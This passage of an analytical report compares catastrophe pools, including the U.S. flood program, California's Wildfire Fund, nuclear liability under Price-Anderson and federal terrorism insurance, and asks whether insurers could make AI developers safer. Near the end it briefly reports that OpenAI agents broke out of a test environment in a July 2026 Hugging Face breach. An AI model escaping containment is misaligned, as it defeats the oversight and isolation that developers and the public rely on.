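- GAO's estimates cover only existing policyholders in single-family main homes. Help for new customers would bring in more of the people who need cover, but nobody knows how many would join or what they would cost.
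- Private insurers want their own customers to qualify. Otherwise the aid would give the federal program an advantage over them.

Correct prices would not repay the old debt either. GAO estimated that repaying it over 30 years would take a surcharge of about 20%, even if Congress waived the interest and everyone paid the full price. With interest and the current limits on price increases, the surcharge would start at 60%. Either surcharge would make current members pay for past discounts, and more of them would leave.

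In 2022 FEMA asked Congress to cancel the debt and pay for the remaining discounts directly. The program would then pay all claims from any flood up to the size expected once in 20 years, about $10.5 billion, and Congress would pay for anything larger. Even with those reforms, FEMA estimated only a 75% chance that the program could do this and still have money left after ten years.

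## Collecting the money before or after the loss: wildfire, nuclear and terrorism cover

Some schemes settle in advance who will supply the money for a loss too large for any insurer, whereas the flood program borrows after a bad year. California's electric utilities and their customers pay into a fund before a fire happens. Owners of American nuclear plants owe most of their share only after an accident. Insurers that cover terrorism get help from the Treasury after an attack, and the Treasury can later recover much of what it paid from businesses that buy insurance.

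The best time to collect depends heavily on how often the pool will need the money. In the earlier example of a $5 billion pool, capital cost 8% a year, so keeping a dollar ready costs about 8 cents a year. If the pool needs that dollar one year in six, the expected claim on it is about 17 cents a year, and the holding cost is tolerable. If the pool needs it one year in 1,000, the expected claim is a tenth of a cent and the holding cost is 80 times as much. On cost alone, members should prepay for fairly frequent losses and pay later for rare ones. But members who wait to pay may not have the money when the pool needs it.

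### California's Wildfire Fund

California utilities owe damages for fires their equipment starts even if they were not negligent, as AP's *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* explains. After the Camp Fire of November 2018, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) faced about $30 billion in claims and filed for bankruptcy. The state responded in July 2019 with AB 1054, a law that set up the Wildfire Fund to keep utilities solvent after a catastrophic fire.

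The law's designers wanted the fund to be able to pay about $21 billion in claims, with half the money coming from utility shareholders and half from electricity customers. The shareholders of PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric put in $7.5 billion at the start and agreed to add $300 million a year for ten years. Customers pay through a charge on their bills that runs until 2035.

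The fund is therefore only partly prefunded. According to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees it, the fund had $14.4 billion in assets at the end of March 2026. Over the previous three months, customers paid in $213 million, or about $850 million a year, and investments earned $103 million. Much of the remaining capacity will come from charges on future electricity bills.

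#### How a utility draws on the fund

A claim goes through these steps:

1. A utility's equipment starts a fire. Victims claim against the utility, and so do their home insurers, which want back what they have paid their policyholders. (Lawyers call the insurers' claims subrogation.)
2. The utility settles the claims or loses in court. It pays the first $1 billion in a year itself, usually from its own insurance.
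3. The fund reimburses the rest, provided the utility used reasonable business judgment in settling. The fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, checks this.
4. The utility applies to the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether it had acted prudently before the fire.
5. If it had, its shareholders repay nothing. If it had not, they repay the fund up to a limit.

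Under AB 1054, a utility is prudent if it acted as a reasonable utility would have in good faith, given what it knew at the time. Utilities ordinarily have to prove that their costs were reasonable before they can pass them on to customers. A utility with a valid safety certificate is presumed to have acted reasonably, and has to prove it only if critics raise "serious doubt" about its conduct. The certificate requires, among other things, an approved wildfire plan and executive pay that depends partly on safety.

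Over any three-year period, shareholders repay at most 20% of the equity they have invested in the utility's power lines and related equipment. Suppose that equity is $20 billion and the fund pays $12 billion for a fire that the utility imprudently caused. Shareholders repay $4 billion, and the fund bears the other $8 billion. The limit does not apply if the utility showed conscious or willful disregard for safety, or if it had no valid certificate.

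This order gets money to victims without waiting for a ruling on the utility, but the ruling can take years. The fund has had claims from three fires, and PG&E's equipment was involved in the first two, the Kincade Fire of 2019 and the Dixie Fire of 2021. PG&E puts its liabilities for Dixie at $2.15 billion, which leaves about $1.15 billion for the fund to pay. PG&E did not apply for a review of the two fires until November 2025, and the commission scheduled a proposed decision for 13 November 2026. More than seven years after the law passed, we still have very little evidence of how strict the prudence test is in practice.

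### What the Eaton fire did to the fund

The Eaton fire began on 7 January 2025 in Southern California Edison's territory, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and was the second most destructive fire in California's history. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints* (2026) reports that investigators have found Edison's equipment sparked it. The fund's chief financial officer told the council in May 2026 that the fire could be a "terminal event" for the fund.

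Public figures allow a rough check on that warning. Particle News' *Insured Eaton Fire Claims Could Exhaust California's $21 Billion Wildfire Fund* cites state documents that estimate insured losses at up to $15.2 billion. Two insurers' claims have reportedly settled at an average of 55 cents on the dollar, and at that rate all insurers would receive up to $8.4 billion. Owners also have uninsured losses. RAND's *Why Quick Compensation Hasn't Replaced Eaton Fire Lawsuits—So Far* (2026) counts nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed structure, and says Edison's compensation program has calculated an average of just over $850,000 for each destroyed home after insurance. If each of those properties cost that much, they would add about $5.1 billion.

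After Edison pays the first $1 billion, the fund would owe about $12.5 billion. That is most of the $14.4 billion it had in March, and the estimate leaves out deaths, injuries, smoke damage, lost business and legal fees. The fire will probably use up the money the fund already has, but it would exhaust the fund only if claims also used up the roughly $8 billion that customers still have to pay in by 2035. However, two settlements are weak evidence of what thousands of claims will cost, and juries could award much more than Edison has been offering.

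The 2019 wildfire fund was meant to spread the cost of many fires across three utilities until the mid-2030s. Edison's shareholders contributed less than a third of the money that came from shareholders, but one Edison fire in the fund's sixth year may use up nearly all of the fund. With only three members, the fund got almost no protection from the law of large numbers. It let the utilities spread costs over time, which works only if the first very large loss comes late.

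#### Money in the fund and money for victims

A full fund does not guarantee that victims are paid quickly, because the utility has to settle with them before the fund reimburses it. After the Thomas and Woolsey fires, which Edison's equipment also caused, it took more than two years to agree on how mediation would work. The first trial over the Eaton fire is due in January 2027, two years after the fire.

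Edison opened its Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program in October 2025 as an alternative to lawsuits. RAND found that the program made offers, on average, within 36 days of receiving a substantially complete claim, and that claimants accepted about 80% of the offers. By 30 October 2026, Edison had offered about $1.1 billion and paid over $625 million, according to T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026).

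Still, by October claimants had filed for only about a quarter of the properties with a destroyed structure, while tens of thousands of people and organizations were pursuing lawsuits. RAND gives several reasons. The program opened nearly ten months after the fire, when many victims already had lawyers. Edison designed and runs it, so some victims distrust it. It also deducts the insurance a claimant has available, even if the insurer is refusing to pay. RAND recommends opening such programs sooner, under a neutral administrator, and deducting only what insurers have actually paid. A pool could easily write all three changes into its rules before a loss.

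Edison also needed cash to settle claims quickly. In May 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the fund advance money for early and reasonable settlements, so Edison does not have to raise all of it first. A pool that only reimburses its members needs a similar arrangement, because a member may run short of cash long before the pool does.

### Refilling the fund

In September 2025 California passed SB 254, which closed the old fund to fires that started after 19 September 2025 and created a separate account of up to $18 billion for later fires. Customers and shareholders will again provide the money, over ten more years, as InsuranceNewsNet's *After ever-costlier California fires, new study could shape state's response* reports. The law also authorized up to $10 billion in bonds, according to United Policyholders' *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe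 Fund*.

Separating the accounts protects victims of future fires from the Eaton claims. But in August 2026 the administrator was still planning how and when to start funding the new account. If a large fire came early, the state would have to borrow against future bills and contributions. In that respect the new account is more like a scheme that collects after the loss.

SB 254 also ordered a study, which the administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, delivered in April 2026 as *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes*. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that a fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75% chance of staying solvent for 20 years. That is about twice what the 2025 law promised.

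Even $36 billion would leave the fund more likely to fail than European rules allow an insurer to be. A 75% chance of lasting 20 years equals a 1.4% chance of failure each year, nearly three times the 0.5% limit. An insurer at that limit would have a 90% chance of lasting 20 years. The study's other options include a permanent fund, a quick-payment facility for victims, changes to utilities' liability, and a state-run program to insure that liability.

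In an assessment that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2026, the Public Utilities Commission similarly called the present system "not sustainable" and expected the fund to fall short of claims from future fires, according to Taylor's *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails*.

#### Who pays when the fund runs short

Politicians agree that the fund is too small but disagree about who should make up the difference. Newsom wanted to stop home insurers from recovering their payouts from utilities. That would have preserved the fund by moving the cost to insurers, who warned that premiums could rise by as much as 50%. Legislators rejected the idea and negotiated a smaller bill, SB 492, to speed up payments to victims. The utilities said the bill did too little to reduce their risk, and it failed on 1 September 2026 when the Assembly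 declined to vote on it.

The utilities have since asked for a permanent cap on what shareholders pay for catastrophic fires, including those caused by a utility's imprudence. Customers might have to pay the excess, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026). The companies argue that fire risk has lowered their credit ratings and that customers already pay for this through higher interest costs. PG&E is deferring $2 billion of spending. Consumer groups reply that shareholders protected from the cost have less reason to prevent fires, and they point to Edison's profit, which rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025.

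That profit is weak evidence about who will finally pay for the Eaton fire, because the commission has not yet judged Edison's conduct. The utilities' argument about interest costs is sound but incomplete. A cap would lower those costs by moving the risk to customers, who would gain only if the saving were worth more than the risk they took on, and the companies' word is not enough to show that it would be.

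### How nuclear plants pay after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act combines a small amount of ordinary insurance with a much larger promise to pay after an accident. The owner of each large reactor must buy all the liability cover that private insurers will sell. The owner must also join an industry plan in which, according to the statute as OpenJurist reproduces it, most of the premium is "deferred" until an accident's costs exceed that cover. This deferred premium is a retrospective assessment, which members owe only after a loss.

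The amounts below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Retrospective assessment | All 95 reactors in the plan, whoever was at fault | $158.0 million each, $15.0 billion in total |
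| Surcharge, if claims exceed the first two layers | The same reactors | Up to $7.9 million each, about $750 million in total |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, until Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The primary cover was $450 million until January 2024, and regulators adjust the assessment for inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society. The total also depends on how many reactors take part, since each one that leaves reduces the second layer by $158 million. The 95 reactors in the plan include one that has closed.

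#### The yearly limit

An owner pays at most about $24.7 million a year per reactor toward the assessment, so paying the full $158 million takes seven years. In the first year after an accident, the assessment would raise about $2.3 billion from the whole industry, bringing the total with primary insurance to about $2.8 billion.

Because the payments are delayed, the promised $15 billion would be worth about $12.6 billion on the day of the accident, assuming 5% interest and a first payment a year later. But spreading the payments makes the bill manageable for the owners. An owner of 20 reactors would owe $3.2 billion in total, but no more than about $494 million in any year.

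Victims might not have to wait seven years. If a year's claims exceed the money coming in, the statute requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, to borrow from the Treasury. The commission must also guarantee the assessments if the industry seems unable to pay them on time. It can give an owner in hardship more time to pay, with interest. The industry eventually bears the cost, but the government supplies cash in the meantime and takes the risk that some owners never pay.

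Once claims pass 15% of the second layer, or about $2.25 billion, further payments need a federal court's plan for who gets paid first. This stops the earliest claimants from taking all the money before people whose illnesses develop slowly can claim. It also delays payment, at about the point where the first year's money would be running out anyway.

#### What Congress has promised

The nuclear industry owes nothing beyond roughly $16.3 billion. If claims use up the second layer, Congress must determine whether victims need more relief, but it has not promised to pay for it. The Congress sitting at the time could use tax money, charge the industry more or leave some victims short.

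#### From government indemnity to industry assessment

When the act became law in 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for nuclear plants, so the government promised another $500 million of taxpayers' money, making $560 million in all. Plant owners paid the government a small fee for that promise.

In 1975 Congress decided to replace the government's promise with assessments on the industry, at first no more than $5 million per reactor. The government's share then shrank as insurers offered more cover and new reactors opened. By 1982 the 80 large reactors could be charged up to $400 million in total, and private insurers covered another $160 million. Together these came to exactly $560 million, so the federal indemnity for large commercial plants ended. The maximum assessment per reactor is now more than 30 times its original level. In 2024 Congress extended the act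 to the end of 2065.

This history is encouraging for anyone designing a pool for a new industry. The government carried most of the risk when there were few plants, then withdrew in stages that the law tied to the industry's capacity. The handover worked partly because the number of reactors was growing quickly and because total cover stayed at $560 million for 25 years. Inflation cut the real value of that cover by more than half, so victims had less protection at the end of the handover than at the start.

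#### Three Mile Island

The largest American test was the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers opened an office nearby within days and paid living expenses to families who had left the area. They later settled claims for lost income and other economic harm. Lawsuits over illness continued into the 2000s. The total came to about $71 million, including legal costs.

That was roughly half of the $140 million in private cover at the time, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing. The case is good evidence that private insurers can handle a frightening accident quickly when little radiation escapes. It doesn't show whether 95 reactor owners would pay $158 million each, because no American accident has led to an assessment.

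### How the terrorism program works

After the attacks of 2001, insurance against terrorism almost disappeared, and companies without it found it hard to borrow for large buildings. Jimi Grande of NAMIC, the insurers' trade association, says that terrorists adapt to defenses and that insurers can't see data on attempted attacks because it is secret (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

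Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but businesses don't have to buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. In return, the Treasury pays part of very large losses and charges insurers nothing in advance.

The terms have changed with each renewal. Under the current law, from 2019, a claim would work like this:

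1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism. Insured losses must exceed $5 million.
2. The program pays only if the industry's losses from certified acts pass $200 million in the year. This is the trigger.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance that the act covers.
4. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
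5. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more.

An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and $700 million of claims pays a deductible of $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury pays the other $400 million. If the same insurer had $2 billion of premiums, its deductible would be $400 million and the Treasury would pay only $240 million. The deductible grows with an insurer's premiums, which matters for solvency because a company with little premium income but several policies in one city center could otherwise owe far more than it had.

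#### Getting the money back

The Treasury recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. The required amount is

1.4 × (industry retention − losses that insurers paid themselves)

and zero if the result is negative. The industry retention is the smaller of two sums: the year's total insured losses, and insurers' combined deductibles averaged over the previous three years. The examples below assume that those deductibles average $50 billion.

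| | $30 billion attack | $80 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $18 billion | $35 billion |
| Treasury pays at first | $12 billion | $45 billion |
| Retention | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Required surcharge | $16.8 billion | $21 billion |
| Treasury's position afterwards | $4.8 billion gain | $24 billion loss |

For the smaller attack, the program works as a loan from taxpayers that policyholders repay with an extra 40%. For the larger one, it is mostly a subsidy, although the Treasury can choose to recover more than required. The program has cost taxpayers almost nothing so far, as supporters often say, but only because there has been no claim. A program with a 1% yearly chance of paying $45 billion would also have cost nothing in most decades.

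#### Renewal

The program expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it through 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the two bills set different thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one text. The Senate bill's sponsors had also proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Given this support, renewal looks very likely, but there is no federal commitment for 2028 until a final bill becomes law.

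Congress let the program lapse briefly at the end of 2014. Exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators then took effect automatically, and terrorism cover became unavailable across the country, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from Sen. Crapo's office. The renewal's sponsors have a reason to stress the danger, but their account is consistent with how insurers now write contracts, and many insurers are already negotiating policies that run past 2027.

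Certification is another weak point because an official decides whether the program applies, perhaps under political pressure and before investigators know who was responsible. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, though insured losses there were small. The House bill would double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029, and would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun considering an event (Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026)). Insurers would then know that a decision was coming, but an official would still make it.

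### Comparing the three

| | Wildfire Fund (2019) | Nuclear liability | Terrorism program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members pay in a year without a loss | About $850 million from customers, plus $300 million from shareholders in the first ten years | Premiums for $500 million of cover per site | Nothing to the Treasury |
| Money ready at once | $14.4 billion in March 2026 | $500 million | Insurers' own capital |
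| Most the scheme could pay | About $21 billion in total | About $16.3 billion per accident | $100 billion a year, including insurers' share |
| Who pays after the money runs out | Utilities, their customers or victims | Congress decides | Congress decides |
| Largest claim so far | The Eaton fire, which may exhaust it | About $71 million | None |

#### Price

The nuclear arrangement is far cheaper in ordinary years. Keeping $15 billion ready at an 8% cost of capital would cost the industry $1.2 billion a year, or about $12.6 million per reactor. If an accident that needs the whole sum has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected assessment is about $158,000 per reactor a year.

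Wildfires are much more common. CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency, attributes at least seven of California's 20 most destructive fires to the three utilities. The Wildfire Fund had claims from three fires within six years of opening, so prefunding it was reasonable. But its designers wrongly treated $21 billion as enough for more than a decade, when one bad fire could use up most of it.

The terrorism program looks like the cheapest of the three to insurers because the Treasury charges no fee for its promise to share their losses. Somebody still bears that risk, and a fee could make its price visible, though nobody has the data to set one accurately.

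#### Certainty of payment

Money already in a fund is the most reliable, since no member has to find it after a disaster, but it covers losses only up to the fund's balance. Victims of the Eaton fire can rely on $14.4 billion with some confidence, while people who lose their homes in a later fire depend on contributions that the new account has hardly begun to collect.

Victims of a nuclear accident are protected more by a legal promise to pay than by money already collected. The statute names the payers, fixes each one's share, and requires the government to cover delays in payment. The main uncertainties are when victims will be paid and what Congress will do if claims exceed the ceiling. The terrorism program depends on political decisions to renew it and to certify an attack, although the formula leaves little to dispute once the Secretary has certified one.

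#### Members' ability to pay after a shared disaster

Members owe an assessment when they are least able to pay it. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down every reactor in the country within about fourteen months. If American regulators did the same after an accident, owners would owe $24.7 million a year on each reactor while it earned nothing. Most could probably pay, since the sum is modest for a large power company and many owners also sell electricity from other sources. A firm that owned only a few reactors might be unable to pay, and the government's guarantee would then have to cover its share.

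The Wildfire Fund avoids this problem only for the money it has already collected. Only three utilities belong to it, and they face the same droughts, winds and worried investors. In August 2026 the shares of Edison and PG&E fell sharply because a bill did not move more costs to insurers. A large assessment on all three utilities after another fire like Eaton would be hard to collect without raising electricity bills.

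Terrorism surcharges have the broadest base because commercial policyholders across the economy pay them. If an attack destroys part of one city, most of those businesses can still contribute. This is the strongest argument for collecting afterwards through the state, and it applies best when payers far outnumber the firms that could cause or suffer the loss. A handful of large companies can't spread a loss this way, however their shares are calculated.

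#### Taxpayer exposure

California's scheme puts little of the cost directly on taxpayers, but nearly every household in the utilities' territory contributes through its electricity bill, according to how much power it uses rather than how much it earns. After a nuclear accident, taxpayers could have to cover assessments that reactor operators pay late or not at all, plus whatever share of the losses above $16.3 billion Congress assigns to them. Under the terrorism program, taxpayers would supply most of the money after a very large attack and might not get it all back.

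A mixture would avoid some of these weaknesses. A pool for rare losses could hold enough cash for the first year or two of claims, assess members for the next layer in fixed yearly installments, and arrange a government loan to cover claims until the installments come in, repaid with interest on a written schedule. The nuclear scheme comes closest, but its $500 million of ready money is small compared with the roughly $2.35 billion it would collect from reactors in the first year. Nobody knows how well the larger promises in these schemes would hold. Reactor owners have never been assessed for an accident, the Treasury's terrorism program has never had to pay for an attack, and the Wildfire Fund is only now facing a loss that could approach its limit.

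## Making the pool reduce accidents

A pool that can pay for a disaster may also make one more likely, because members have less reason to prevent losses that the pool will cover. Insurers can reduce this moral hazard, and sometimes they more than offset it. Their success depends largely on what they can learn about the firms they insure.

### Six tools and the information they need

| Tool | Effect on the member | What the insurer must know |
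|---|---|---|
| Prices tied to risk | Care lowers the premium | Which visible features predict losses |
| Deductible | The member pays the first part of each loss | The size of the loss, and whether the member can pay its part |
| Inspection | Someone finds faults before they do harm | What to look for, with enough access to see it |
| Conditions of cover | The member must take specific precautions | Which precautions work, and whether the member keeps them up |
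| Safety research | Better precautions become available | What causes losses |
| Refusal to insure | The most dangerous firms must improve or close, if cover is compulsory | Which firms are the most dangerous |

A deductible requires the least information, but it has no effect on a firm that closes before its victims file claims. Inspection requires more information but can change behavior directly. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer.

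Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research. If one finds a cheap way to prevent fires, its rivals can offer lower premiums to the same customers. Even so, car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. A single pool would keep more of the benefit of its research.

Insurers can influence a firm by refusing to cover it only if the firm needs insurance. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that insurers' retreat from AI will push the industry toward clearer safety standards, as nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication normal. That may be true of ordinary businesses, but a developer as rich as Anthropic can ignore a refusal unless the law or its customers require insurance.

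### Underground fuel tanks in Michigan

The most detailed evidence that insurance can reduce accidents comes from *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), which compared leaks from underground fuel tanks, mainly at gas stations, in three neighboring states.

Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund, financed mainly by a fuel tax. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 per tank a year, regardless of the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and its tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

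Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One insurer's 2004 prices ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20%. In 1997, one of three insurers would not cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks.

The researchers used state records of about 236,000 tanks. They left 1995 out of the comparison because Michigan switched halfway through the year.

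| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched) | 6.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Across roughly 26,000 sites and eight years, that comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million.

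About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. The rest came from sites that eventually closed, because Michigan's leakiest sites closed sooner. The closure rate was almost the same in both states, so it does not explain the difference. Premiums gave owners a reason to act early. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early could save about $3,300 in premiums, while bringing the work forward cost about $2,700.

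The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites, and the switch would account for about 2,000 avoided leaks instead of 3,200. Only one state switched, so anything else that was specific to Michigan after 1995 could be mistaken for an effect of insurance. Owners might also have hidden leaks from their insurers to avoid higher premiums, though concealment risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of their coverage.

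Michigan also tied the price to risk at the same time as it stopped subsidizing it. Michigan's continuing sites cut their tanks by 16% while numbers in the other states barely changed, but a high flat fee might also have led owners to remove tanks. The age of the tanks is better evidence for risk pricing. The number of tanks over 20 years old per continuing site stayed level in Michigan but rose 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. The study is therefore strong evidence against cheap flat-fee cover and somewhat weaker evidence for risk pricing on its own. Yin and colleagues called for others to repeat it in the nine states that had since closed their funds.

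Fines may do little to prevent leaks at small firms. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that these firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt. Fines come after a leak, whereas an insurer collects its premium before one happens.

### When insurers are protected too

Insurers can also become less careful when someone else shares their losses. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, compared American insurers' property cover, where the government does not intervene, with their terrorism cover, where the Treasury shares large losses without charging in advance. Using data on hundreds of firms' policies, they found that insurers spread their risks much less widely in terrorism cover, which they call "tentative evidence" of moral hazard.

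Their caution is justified, because buyers of terrorism cover may cluster in big cities for reasons unrelated to the federal program. The study also concerns how insurers chose their risks and does not show whether policyholders did less to protect their buildings. It is still a warning for an AI pool, because a free government promise to cover the largest losses gives the pool less reason to employ the engineers who might prevent them.

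### Inspections and peer pressure at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and regularly inspects the plants it covers. It uses the inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. This suggests that a specialist insurer can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but it doesn't show that the surcharges made any plant safer.

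INPO depends on plant operators monitoring one another. Companies lend it engineers, and each has a reason to press careless operators to improve, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against them all. Operators always had that reason, and from 1975 the law also made every reactor owner liable for part of the cost of an accident at any plant. Yet they formed an effective safety body only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The small chance of a large bill was apparently not enough to make them organize.

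In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. The insurers' share in that fall is unknown. Government regulators and INPO also pressed plants to improve safety, and owners wanted to keep their expensive plants running. There is no group of uninsured plants to serve as a comparison, as the publicly insured tanks in Illinois did.

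### Trout's conditions for safer insurance

Trout's 2025 article tries to explain why insurance improves safety in some industries but not others. He joined the AI insurer AIUC after doing the research, which the company did not fund. He now has a commercial interest in the subject, but readers can check his argument against the cases.

In his account, insurance can reduce harm only if firms would otherwise take too little care, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. For example, suppose a judgment-proof developer worth $1 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The developer can lose only $1 billion, so the safeguard would save it just $5 million a year, too little to justify buying it. An insurer that has promised to pay the full $10 billion would save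 $50 million a year, so it has good reason to require the safeguard.

Firms may also neglect safety because they are racing for market share, because rivals can copy their safety research, because they expect a bailout, or because their founders are overconfident. Trout expects insurers to correct such failings best under these conditions:

- The policies are large and the members few, so inspecting each one is worth the cost. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.
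- The feared loss is catastrophic, so the insurer can't afford to wait for claims before studying the risk.
- The insurer specializes in one industry, or its members own it.
- One insurer dominates the market, so rivals can't take the benefit of its safety work.
- Liability is clear and strict, so preventing harm pays better than hiring lawyers.

Insurers are worse at reducing small, frequent accidents, harm that takes decades to appear, and crime, since criminals adapt. Trout cites studies that found insurance for oil spills and leaking tanks reduced harm, but insurance for routine pollution had a weak or harmful effect. He expects the least reduction in harm from public compensation funds with flat charges, such as the American oil spill fund, whose main income is a tax on each barrel.

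Two of the conditions can work against each other if the law changes. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge a firm by what its industry normally does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout concedes this and prefers strict liability partly for that reason. He also acknowledges that his model needs more empirical testing. He drew the conditions largely from known successes and failures, so we should expect them to fit those cases.

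### The weak record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect liability insurers to do little for AI safety, and they base much of their case on cyber insurance. Trout disagrees with their conclusion but reports several of their findings. Cyber insurers have struggled to price individual firms' risk, so premiums depend heavily on easily verified facts, such as a firm's size and sector. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so old claims quickly become a poor guide to future losses.

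In their most damaging example, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the firm that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the chance of losing a lawsuit, but the firm learns less about how to prevent the next attack. A separate 2021 study found that new data and technology had changed cyber insurers' behavior very little.

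In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums, partly because they excluded or limited catastrophic losses. Their good profits therefore aren't a reason to dismiss these criticisms, since they reflect how well insurers protected themselves more than how secure their customers were.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they generally require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intrusions on individual devices. This shows that insurers can enforce a minimum standard even for a fast-changing technology, but Trout gives no figures showing that these changes reduced breaches.

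He also argues that crude prices are useful because they discourage firms from doing too much of a risky activity. If an AI developer's premium doubles when it doubles the use of its models, it has a reason to expand more slowly. This is a fair point, but such prices, like a fee based only on compute, don't reward safeguards.

His strongest reply is that lawmakers can remove the reward for hiding evidence. Laws that require firms to disclose breaches have made incidents harder to hide, and strict liability would make evidence of carelessness less important. But insurers can't make those changes themselves, and American liability law for AI is far from settled.

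### Judging the risk of a frontier model

An insurer could learn most of what it needed to know about a fuel tank from its age, material and number of walls. Nobody has a comparable list of factors for an AI model. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests basing premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys the model. Insurers would charge more where the risk was unclear, so developers could lower their premiums by sharing more information.

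Trout adds that red teaming a live AI system is cheap, whereas nobody could test a working reactor that way. But developers would still know far more about their models than insurers would.

Setting conditions of cover looks more practical than fine-tuning prices. An insurer could check whether a developer protects its model weights, isolates models during tests and monitors what its agents do. Weil attributes the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test, to weakened safeguards and failed containment. An inspector can notice that a supposedly isolated test system has a route to the internet without knowing the exact chance of an escape. It is much harder to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon while working exactly as designed, and insurers have no obvious advantage in judging that.

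The argument is also weaker for the richest developers, because a company that can pay for a $10 billion accident itself already has the financial reason to be careful that the $1 billion developer lacked. Insurance could still make such a company safer if competition or overconfidence makes it careless, but those effects are harder to measure than wealth. If the insurer inspects badly, cover could make the company less careful.

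### Whether a captive defeats the purpose

The largest developers could meet an insurance requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. In a year without a claim, the premiums stay within the corporate group. After an accident, the group pays the victims with its own money. The developer therefore has much the same reason to be careful as it would without insurance, and no outsider has a reason to inspect it.

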